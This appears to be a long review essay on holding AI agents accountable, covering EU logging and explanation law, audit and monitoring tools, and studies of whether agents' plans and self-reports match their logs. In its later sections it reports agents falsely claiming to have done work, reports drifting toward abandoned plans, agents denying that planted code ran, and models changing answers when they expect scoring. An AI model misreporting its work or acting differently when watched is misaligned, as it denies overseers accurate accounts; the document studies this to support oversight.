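Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it does not require the logs to be hashed or signed. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. An agent that only drafts and sends office email would probably not count as high-risk.

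### Inspection, mediation and reconstruction

Before an agent goes into use, an inspector can read its code and settings but cannot see what the agent will do. In the email case, the inspector might notice that the email tool keeps no log or that the agent can query customer records without approval.

Software placed between an agent and its tools can inspect each action as it happens, stop it if necessary and write a protected record of it. The software has access only to what passes through it, so its record may show which agent called the email tool but not who began the chain of requests. An investigator who arrives later can combine records from several systems, but cannot recover a detail that left no trace or prove that nobody edited an unprotected log. *Auditable Agents* concludes that an organisation needs measures before, during and after an agent's actions, and supports each with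 evidence from tools that its own researchers built.

A program called Agent Audit scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent involved tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. The paper argues that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to leave trustworthy evidence, even though the flaws are not gaps in logging. That is plausible, but the total probably exaggerates the problem, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad powers.

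A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time a person takes to approve an action, but the delay from the software's checks is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Because Aegis also writes signed, hash-chained records, its short delays make it hard to argue that good logs would slow agents down too much.

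The reconstruction experiments tested whether an investigator could work without logs. Groups of four to six agents produced a text together, and the researchers tried to work out which agent had written each part. Their method slightly alters each agent's choice of words in a pattern that someone with the right key can detect. It attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens, the word fragments that models produce, to the correct agent. In a harder test without agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent. Other methods reached at most 4.2 per cent, but even the higher figure is too low to justify blaming a particular agent. The method also has to be running before the agents write anything, and it can show which agent wrote a passage but not which agent sent an email.

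The paper proposes that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that answers one question about each part of the verdict and another about what happens when logs are missing. According to its sample card, Aegis records the chain of delegation only partly and has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. The paper does not report a complete audit of any deployed system.

### From records to shares of responsibility

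A log can list everyone involved in a harm without showing how much each contributed. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* proposes a way to calculate this. Provenance here means a record of how an outcome came about, including which components influenced which. The paper requires it to measure each party's contribution, be based on verified records of what happened, and be available early enough for someone to intervene.

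To find how much a party contributed to a harm, the paper subtracts one probability from another:

$$\text{contribution}=P(\text{harm, as events went})-P(\text{harm, without the party's decisions})$$

The second probability removes or neutralises only the party's relevant decisions and keeps everything else the same as far as possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the disclosure was 90 per cent likely as things were, but would have been only 20 per cent likely if the manager had not let the agent read every customer record. The manager's contribution is then 0.7. Each party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution, provided it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, bear the remainder.

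This is a version of the but-for test, so if either of two mistakes alone would certainly have led to the disclosure, each contribution is zero. The formula also does not determine the institutions' share. That share is whatever the individual parties do not bear, but the formula only makes the individual shares proportional to the contributions, without setting their size.

The paper's experiments test whether software can predict from an agent's early steps that it will fail, which is an easier task. On four sets of test tasks, trained monitors did clearly better than chance. On web tasks, the estimated risk of failure was 0.51 after a badly aimed search but 0.09 when the agent was backtracking productively. Such a warning could help someone stop an agent in time. The paper also attributes the bad search to the developer of the search tool, for not setting limits on it. But a step that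 predicts failure doesn't necessarily cause it, and the researchers themselves linked the search to the developer.

### What a log leaves out

The usual objection to relying on logs is that they record what an agent did but not why, a problem the formal definition of answerability also has. The five-part verdict has no place for reasons, so an auditor could complete it without knowing whether the agent rewrote the email to follow the policy or to get past the check.

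Often this does not matter, because the colleague either approved the email or did not. The pattern of actions can also give some evidence of purpose. Ten slightly different drafts in a minute would look like an attempt to get past the check, which is one reason to record failed attempts.

Kroll compares AI systems with government offices. We hold an office to account by asking for a selective explanation at a useful level of detail, because a full causal explanation of what happened in each official's brain would be too complex to mean anything. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation of a model's workings, but it does not remove the need for reasons, since officials can explain themselves when questioned. A log can help the questioner check those explanations but cannot replace them.

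Another objection is that a full log is a privacy risk. If the log contains both drafts, it holds another copy of Ms Okafor's address and phone number, which may leak or be kept longer than the company's original purpose requires. *Auditable Agents* suggests recording selectively, redacting, encrypting or storing hashes. It acknowledges that it has not established which of these methods keeps enough detail for an audit, or how to reconcile full records with data protection laws that require organisations to hold as little personal data as possible.

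Mih and colleagues recommend allowing the outside service to hold only a hash while the company keeps the content under its own controls. In the email case, the privacy regulator could ask the company for the email, compute its hash and compare it with the registered one. This protects Ms Okafor from the service but not from the company, which could delete the email. The regulator could not recover the email from the hash, and so could no longer judge what it disclosed. Companies therefore have to decide how long a complaint remains possible and keep the content for at least that long.

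### Whether people can read the records

Even a complete and protected log is of little use if its readers miss what matters in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays a trace of its plans, actions and screenshots.

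In the first study, participants asked the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. It matters who writes the record, because a log from the shop's own system would have listed two items.

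The second study compared three formats for summarising finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with text citing evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can make readers less careful.

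In the third study, a new display built around requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 per cent against 73. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6. With twelve participants these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that users' confidence is not a reliable way to judge a display.

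People may not read the trace at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched the agent's actions or reasoning as it worked, and mostly skimmed when they did. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This was partly sensible, because they gave agents small tasks and then checked the resulting code, sometimes line by line. But checking the result works less well for an email, because the recipient may already have read it.

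The volume of work adds to the problem. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. The 12 researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) reported agent runs lasting from under half an hour to more than 19 hours, and had difficulty telling how the results advanced their goals. A reader short of time may turn to the agent's closing summary, but the agent also writes that, and it may not match the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) discusses this problem.

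Better displays help with some of this. In an experiment for *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw an agent's work as a structured workflow recalled 94 per cent of its main steps on average, significantly more than people who saw the chat. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display on 20 people, who answered questions about agents' runs faster and more accurately with it than with the ordinary log. The questions were multiple-choice, and some were about where an error lay or what caused it. People answering those questions already knew there was an error to find, whereas an auditor often has to discover that first.

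Software can also turn the trace into a shorter explanation. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the agent's goal into requirements. At each step, the system checks whether the agent acted as if a requirement had been met and whether the trace contains evidence that it had. Each piece of evidence must point to a particular entry in the trace. In the email case, if the agent sent the email as though it had approval but the trace contained no evidence of approval, the system would label that requirement "ungrounded". A language model then writes the explanation from a structured report of these checks rather than the raw trace.

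The test covered 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools, and a person checked a sample of 32. On a scale from 0 to 1, the structured reports scored 0.816 for fidelity to the trace, while reports that the same model wrote in a single step scored 0.061. The scoring was very strict, since one wrong label made a whole entry count as an error, and the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was small. The finished explanations give a fairer comparison. The human evaluator judged all 32 explanations from the full system at least partly faithful to the trace, against 48 per cent of the 23 that the model wrote directly from the raw trace.

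The system can explain only what the trace contains, so its explanation to the auditor could not include the unrecorded block at 9.04. Human readers are also still needed. When Vineis and colleagues had another language model rate the overall quality of the explanations written directly from the raw trace, it approved 83 per cent of them, while the human evaluator approved 22 per cent.

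## How accountability differs from explainability

Explainability lets people understand how or why a system produced an output. It can supply part of an account, but a fully explainable system may still have no one who answers for it. Suppose the privacy officer receives a perfect explanation of the email, covering which records the agent read, why the policy check blocked the first draft, and which line of the agent's instructions led it to keep Ms Okafor's address. The officer would understand the disclosure, but nobody would have said whether it was acceptable, and nobody would have to do anything about it.

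In *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, the lawyers Moerel and Storm give the example of a company that uses software to make decisions about people. A person affected by a decision asks for the reason, and the explanation is that they belong to a particular ethnic minority. This is accurate and easy to understand, and it suggests that the decision was unlawful. The person can contest the decision as discriminatory, and to keep using the rule, the company must then show that it is not unlawful discrimination. Moerel and Storm conclude that companies owe people information, an explanation and a justification.

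| | Explainability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Anyone with access to the system or its explanations | A party entitled to an answer, such as a customer, regulator or court |
| What they may ask about | Usually one output | Also the decisions to build the system, deploy it and delegate work to it |
| What a good answer contains | The cause of the output | The cause, where it matters, and reasons why the conduct was acceptable |
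| Form of the exchange | One answer may be enough | The questioner can dispute the answer and ask again |
| What follows | Nothing has to | A judgement and possibly a remedy |

The recipient of the email may want to know why the company let an agent read customer records. Analyzing the model can't answer this, because the model played no part in that decision. Busuioc (2020) makes a similar point in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* about public bodies, where software usually advises an official who then decides. The account has to cover both how the software reached its recommendation and what the official did with it. In the email case, it would have to include how the colleague assessed the agent's draft before approving it.

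### Causes and justifications

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. If the office agent kept the address because its instructions required full contact details, that would be a motivating reason, or the nearest thing a language model has to one. A normative reason might be that a courier needed the address. That could be a good reason for the disclosure even if it did not influence the agent.

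Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use this distinction in *Justifiability and AI* to argue that explainability gets too much attention. A proper explanation must give motivating reasons, which they think current methods cannot extract from a complex model. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply without knowing how the model works. Babic and colleagues compare justification to review by an American appeals court, which generally accepts the facts as the trial court found them. The appeals judge checks whether there were legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. The paper concludes that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

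This works best where the result is what matters. One of their examples is a program that decides who receives donated organs. The main moral question is whether the resulting distribution is fair, which a description of the program's calculations would not answer.

Requiring only a justification works less well for the profiling example. The company could cite the person's low income, which might be a good reason to refuse a loan, even though the software refused it because of ethnicity. A good reason that had no influence on the decision should not excuse discrimination. Babic and colleagues criticise explainability methods for producing rationalisations after the event, but a company that only had to justify its decisions could do the same by choosing the most respectable reason available. Accountability for such a decision requires disclosing the actual cause as well as giving a justification.

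### Whether accountability needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, give the best-known defence of explanation as a means to accountability. They do not claim that it is always the right one, and describe it as one tool alongside statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees. In their view, an explanation should show how far a particular input influenced a decision. It should therefore answer at least one of these questions:

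- What were the main factors?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did similar cases get different decisions, or different cases the same one?

Explanations take time and effort, so people do not demand them for everything. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, people generally expect one when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect an error. An investor who loses only their own money owes nobody an explanation, but a client may be entitled to one if the investor loses the client's money. The email case meets all three conditions: the disclosure affected Ms Okafor, the company could still compensate her or change its rules, and the recipient's complaint gave it a reason to look for an error.

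Accountability sometimes requires an explanation. In the United States, a judge who passes a criminal sentence has to explain it, so that the defendant can detect and challenge mistakes. Statistics about the judge's other sentences might reveal a bias, but they could not show what went wrong in this one. Juries do not have to explain their verdicts, partly because fear of public criticism might push them towards popular but legally wrong decisions. This exemption makes juries less accountable in order to keep them more independent.

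People can sometimes answer for their conduct without explaining the mechanism involved. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which relieves pain although scientists still do not fully understand how. A doctor can justify prescribing it by citing clinical trials. A lottery operator can show that the draw followed a fair procedure, though nobody can say why a particular ticket won. Strict liability is a less convincing example, because a manufacturer that pays for harm caused by a badly designed product without explaining the design has not given an account.

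Explanations can also be enough to settle a question. Suppose a court wants to know whether race influenced the decisions of a bank's lending software. An investigator can submit the same application again with only the race changed. If the decision changes, race made a difference, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues think the law requires no further information about how the software works. The bank can keep its code secret. But someone must still bring the case, and a court must order a remedy.

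Babic and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case where an explanation is not enough. A simple, open organ-allocation program weighs all the proper medical factors but also penalises patients who drive a red sports car. Everyone can understand this rule but nobody could defend it, so the explanation gives people a reason to distrust the program.

Explanation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability in general, and how useful it is depends on the complaint. If Ms Okafor wants to know why the agent disclosed her address, the company has to investigate the email that disclosed it. If customers complain that the agent discloses private data too often, a count of the emails that did so would be better evidence than an explanation of any one of them.

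### Which reasons people should have to accept

A justification can be sincere and still fail to persuade its recipient. A bank might defend its credit-scoring software by citing its past success or the scientific quality of the test behind it, but an applicant may doubt that machine learning is reliable, or think it unfair to judge one person by how others have behaved. Giving an account becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, anyone can veto even an accurate and carefully designed system.

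A possible answer from political philosophy is *public reason*, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that John Rawls and others later developed. It requires people who impose rules on others to justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept, without relying on controversial beliefs. David Estlund gives the example that even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, this would not make it acceptable to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The same principle would rule out a housing program that had learned from prejudiced landlords' past decisions to reject tenants of a certain religion. The program might predict those landlords' choices very well, but a rejected tenant could not reasonably be expected to accept that as a justification.

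Public reason settles clear cases more easily than disputed ones. Most people accept that equality matters, but they disagree about which errors a credit score may make and how many. In the email case, Ms Okafor could accept a reason like "the courier needed the address", but "checking every email would slow us down" would probably lead to an argument about how much delay her privacy is worth.

To make such arguments easier, Busuioc says public bodies should prefer interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, over black boxes, whose workings are secret or too complex to understand. Officials could then oversee the software and explain its decisions to citizens. This is sensible advice for a score used to decide who gets a benefit or a prison sentence. It is harder to apply to the office agent, because nobody has an interpretable model that can read documents and write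 emails as well as a large language model can. The office would have to choose between using an agent that is hard to explain and giving the agent less to do.

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations of individual decisions can leave people more dependent on those in power. A common method is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have produced a different result. Moerel and Storm describe a loan applicant with an income of €50,000 who learns that the bank would have granted the loan at €60,000. This gives the applicant a target but no way to question whether €60,000 is a sensible threshold. Many counterfactuals are usually possible, and whoever runs the system decides which ones people receive.

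Pamuk's most worrying example is child protection. Some American authorities use software to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system telling parents what they must change to keep their child, such as stopping drinking, getting mental health treatment or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Publishing the model's technical details would not help much, because most people cannot understand them and would have to rely on experts, many of whom work for private companies.

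Pamuk proposes a system-level justification, in which those responsible defend the whole scheme in terms the public can understand, including how it distributes benefits and burdens. In March 2025, the US State Department announced its "Catch and Revoke" policy, which uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Reported visa revocations reached 1,400 in the first month and a half, and the students received no evidence or grounds. A list of the phrases the tool treats as suspicious would help a student guess what happened. A system-level justification would also have to defend the use of social media posts as evidence and the number of innocent students the policy was likely to affect.

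This addresses the most influential decisions, and it suits agents well because someone always chooses what to delegate to them. But a justified scheme can still treat one person wrongly. The company might have excellent reasons to let an agent handle correspondence and still be unable to justify sending Ms Okafor's address to a stranger. She needs an answer about the email, while the public and the company's other customers have more reason to ask about the scheme.

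### Whether machines should explain more than people do

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) doubt that people can explain their own decisions, an assumption behind many demands for explainable AI. People often do not know what influenced them, and they are good at inventing reasons afterwards. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed and then give a financial reason, and nobody can inspect the officer's brain to find the real one.

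Zerilli and colleagues object to requiring access to a system's inner workings when we accept a few sentences of practical reasoning from a judge or an official, though they do not oppose a right to an explanation. Their example is a report in which a UK House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and finance, even if it was somewhat less accurate. Such a rule could keep out systems that make better decisions than the people they would replace.

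In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill criticises an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also reject its conclusion and specify two kinds of situation that call for higher standards from algorithms.

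The second premise seems doubtful because we do not rely on explanations alone to hold people to account. A manager can question a loan officer and compare their story with what colleagues remember. The officer also risks losing their job by lying, which an agent does not. Thousands of copies of an agent may also make the same mistake. These differences give organisations a reason to test an agent's explanations more strictly than an employee's, though they do not mean that every system should expose its inner workings.

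Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI and people to similar standards for now, so that nobody can avoid a duty to explain by handing the decision to a machine. They also note that computer systems have an advantage because they can store their inputs exactly and repeat the calculation, if designed to do so.

They add that AI feels no social pressure, so it does not need the protection that the law gives juries. This argument was reasonable in 2017 but is less convincing for language models. Arnold and colleagues found that some models change their answers when they expect to be scored.

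### From information to an answer

Even a good explanation has no effect unless somebody can use it. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, Fox (2007) questions the common belief that transparency produces accountability, because publicity works through shame and some institutions are shameless. Fox distinguishes three capacities that an institution may have: providing access to information, answering those who demand an answer, and imposing sanctions or providing a remedy.

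Explainability improves access to information and the quality of the answers, but it does not create a duty to answer or the power to impose a sanction. Fox writes about public institutions, but the distinction applies easily to a company that uses agents.

Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, treat answerability as what makes transparency, interpretability and explainability effective. An organisation's promise of transparency has little force if nobody can call it to account for being opaque. They reviewed official guidelines and declarations on AI and found that the three terms often overlap or change meaning from one document to the next. One of these documents, the Montreal Declaration, requires AI to respect people's autonomy but neither defines autonomy precisely nor provides a way to enforce the principle.

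Williams and colleagues also distinguish information that an organisation must offer from information that others have to seek. A notice that an agent handles the company's email is the first kind, and the agent's reason for writing to this recipient is the second, since hardly anyone would want it until something went wrong. They would decide what an organisation must explain by first asking who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism. Designers who are asked for "an explainable agent" without those answers have very little to work with. For example, the officer investigating the email needs the drafts and the approval, while an engineer fixing the policy check may need only the blocked text.

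Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, argue that a useful explanation may depend on accountability. They imagine a cash machine run by two agents. The user agent asks the customer for an amount, and the parser agent turns the typed text into a number. When a customer types "one hundred", the parser fails. When asked why, it reports that it found a letter instead of a digit.

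The reply is correct but includes nothing about how to recover. The parser has no information about where the text came from or what it was for. The user agent has that information, so if the parser must report its failure to the user agent, the user agent can ask the customer to type the amount in digits. If this happens often, the user agent can bring in another agent that can parse numbers written as words. Baldoni and colleagues conclude that designers should specify who must report to whom, because an agent that can describe a fault may not be the one that can interpret or fix it.

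The example does not prove that software needs a theory of accountability, because an ordinary error message would work just as well in such a small system. The argument is stronger for larger groups of agents, where an error message may reach an agent that has no duty to respond. In the email case, the policy check might report that the draft matched a rule about private data. The office agent could treat this as a problem with the wording, while a privacy officer would recognise a possible breach of the law. If nobody has to send the report to the officer, the office agent would only rewrite the draft, even though the explanation it received was correct.

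### Why explaining one prediction is not enough

Most explainability methods were designed for models that receive one input and produce one output. LIME, for example, can explain why lending software refused an applicant called Steve. It builds a simple linear model that imitates the software for cases close to Steve's, and reports how much weight that model gave his income or debt. Babic and colleagues object that another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a straight line cannot follow a curve along its whole length. That difference alone does not invalidate the explanations, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect it, since debt may be decisive for one applicant and income for another. They would test an explanation by checking whether it still predicts the software's decision when the input changes slightly.

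SHAP, another common method, divides a prediction among the inputs in the way one might divide a bill. Babic and colleagues illustrate the principle with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the fare is $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob books first, it is $15 and Alice adds $5. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\text{Alice}=\frac{10+5}{2}=7.50,\qquad \text{Bob}=\frac{10+15}{2}=12.50.$$

SHAP does the same with inputs such as income and debt, estimating how much each adds to the prediction on average.

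Agents do not fit this pattern because their actions change what they receive next. Let $s_t$ be the information an agent has at step $t$, $a_t$ the action it takes, and $o_{t+1}$ the response from a tool or a person. Then, if the agent keeps everything,

$$s_{t+1}=(s_t,\;a_t,\;o_{t+1}).$$

A method for explaining single predictions explains the action $a_t$ in terms of the input $s_t$. For the last step of the email case, it might correctly show that the agent sent the email because a colleague had approved it. But the agent had written the draft and chosen whom to ask, so it had helped create the input that explains its action. The privacy officer needs an explanation that includes those choices.

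The averaging in SHAP also becomes difficult, because it requires a prediction with each input left out, and nobody can leave out the block and keep the agent's response to it. Testing a counterfactual is harder too. To find out whether the agent would have sent the address without the block, an investigator has to restart the agent from that point in a copy of the company's systems. If the agent then acted differently, the copy would have to imitate how the tools and colleagues would have responded. The investigator would also need many runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

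Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, review the research and find that most of it still concerns single outputs. They think people who deal with an agent want to know why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. The recipient of the email might ask why the information was disclosed, what steps led to the disclosure, and whether they now have to delete the message. A list of influential words in the final draft would hardly help with the last two questions.

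Raza and colleagues propose a standard file, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which would include a summary of the plan, the tools' inputs and outputs, and hashes of the evidence. They have not tested it on a deployed agent. The packet would give the officer better material than a single-step explanation, but someone would still have to decide whether the company should have delegated the task.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

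Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

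Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of a particular decision, because the regulation mentions such an explanation only in its non-binding preamble. Moerel and Storm thought that the right existed but that the lawyers debating it had missed the larger point, which was that companies must be able to justify the rules their software applies either way.

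The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied also suggested that her credit was very good, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal. The Austrian court that referred the case worried that the right would be useless if companies could supply false information and nobody could check it.

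The Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation is mainly meant to let them give their view and contest the decision, so it has to be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that used an agent to reject job applicants could therefore not meet this duty by handing over the agent's log.

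According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a form of counterfactual explanation, and Pamuk's criticism applies if the company provides nothing else. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This lets someone other than the company check the explanation without making the secret public.

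Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a human makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in fields such as employment and education. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

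Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113 (2024) originally set that date for most of the Act and made no exception for Article 86. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Digital Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. A company could therefore argue that the right in Article 86 has no practical effect until then.

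Neither right fits the email case well, because the email was not a decision about Ms Okafor, a colleague approved it, and the agent is probably not high-risk. The GDPR's general accountability requirement is more useful. Under it, the company must be able to show that it handled her data lawfully and fairly. Even if neither article entitles her to an explanation of why the agent kept her address, the company may therefore have to justify the disclosure to a regulator, and she can seek compensation if the disclosure was unlawful.

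## Whether agents' plans and reports match what they did

When the privacy officer asks the office agent what happened, the answer is useful only if agents usually describe their own work correctly. Cranefield and Oren's proposal depends on this more than the other views do. Several studies from 2026 have tested how accurately agents describe their work, mostly with coding agents, whose work leaves detailed logs.

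An agent's task usually produces three records. The agent writes a plan, such as "I'll read the customer's record, draft the email and get it approved". The software around the agent logs each action. When the agent finishes, it writes a self-report, usually its final message. Since the agent doesn't write the log, researchers can check the plan and the self-report against it.

### How to compare the three records

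*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, by Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich, compares coding agents' plans and reports with what the agents did in 5,851 sessions in which developers used them on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls and come from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. About 83 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

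A plan is prose and a log is a list of commands, so the researchers reduced each record to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and executing (running a command or a test). Call the sequences $P$ for the plan, $L$ for the log and $R$ for the report, and let $|P|$ be the number of steps in $P$. $LCS(X,Y)$ is the length of the longest sequence that occurs in both $X$ and $Y$ in the same order, with gaps allowed. The three measures are:

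$$\text{divergence}=1-\frac{LCS(P,L)}{|P|}$$

$$\text{omission}=1-\frac{\text{number of logged actions that the report refers to}}{|L|}$$

$$\text{repair}=\frac{LCS(R,P)}{|R|}-\frac{LCS(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, correct it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one, reads a third and makes another edit, but never runs the tests. Its final message is "I corrected the settings and ran the tests."

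| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, read, write |
| Report | write, execute |

Two of the three planned steps occur in the log in the right order, so divergence is $1-2/3$, or about 0.33. The report mentions one of the five logged actions, so omission is 0.8. The plan contains all of the report's sequence and the log contains half of it, so repair is $1-0.5=0.5$. A positive repair value means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

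If the agent had written only "I corrected the settings", the repair score would be zero, but the omission score would still be 0.8. The false report and the true one get the same omission score, so a high omission score is not evidence of dishonesty.

### Abandoned plans

Both a plan and a log were available for 2,646 sessions. On average, agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of their planned steps, and divergence was 0.36. These figures may be too low, because the comparison covers only types of action, not the specific actions. An agent that planned to run the tests but ran a different command would appear to have kept to its plan.

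Abandoning a planned step is often sensible, since an agent learns things as it works. Divergence from the plan also did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. But divergence matters when somebody agreed to the work because of the plan, as Donald might have agreed to a house's plan for his car.

Users complain that agents depart from plans and misreport what they did. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. Departures from the expected course, such as an approved plan, made up 11.5 per cent of these descriptions, and false accounts of the agent's own actions made up another 10.3 per cent. These percentages are shares of complaints and do not show how often either problem occurs. When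 the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, their answers bore no relation to how common each failure was on Reddit.

### What reports leave out

Self-reports referred to an average of 9.4 per cent of the logged actions. Low coverage is expected, because a report has to be shorter than the log to be useful. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, such a report could cover at most $4/59$, or about 7 per cent, of the actions, even if every claim were true.

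Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report and asked it to work out which types of action the agent had taken. Its answers scored 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented actions. A manager who reads only the final message therefore learns little about how the agent did the work. The score was about the same whether or not the agent had followed its plan, so a report with little detail is not a sign that something went wrong.

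An agent's report is at fault if it leaves out something the reader needed to know. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects where a planted file can run in place of a legitimate software module. Agents set off the planted code in 62 trials. They had expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of these, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem, though a warning would have taken one sentence. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

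### Reports that drift towards the plan

The researchers had a plan, a log and a report for 2,327 sessions, so they could calculate repair, or how much more closely the report matched the plan than the log. The median was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose with divergence from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the log better when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and the plan better when the agent had departed furthest from it.

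Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. Repair can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan, because if the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, which hardly changed the result, but this does not remove the link built into the formulas. The measure is also coarse, because each report contains about four claims.

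The finding is still useful as a warning. Suppose the office agent had planned to consult a manager, asked a colleague instead, and then reported that it had obtained approval as planned. The officer would most need the log in a case like this.

### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims. Simple rules handled claims that named a file or a command, and a language model checked most of the others by looking for a logged action that supported them. To test the model, the researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its results. They agreed with the model on only 56 per cent of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model found support for 67 per cent of the claims, and the researchers for 36 per cent.

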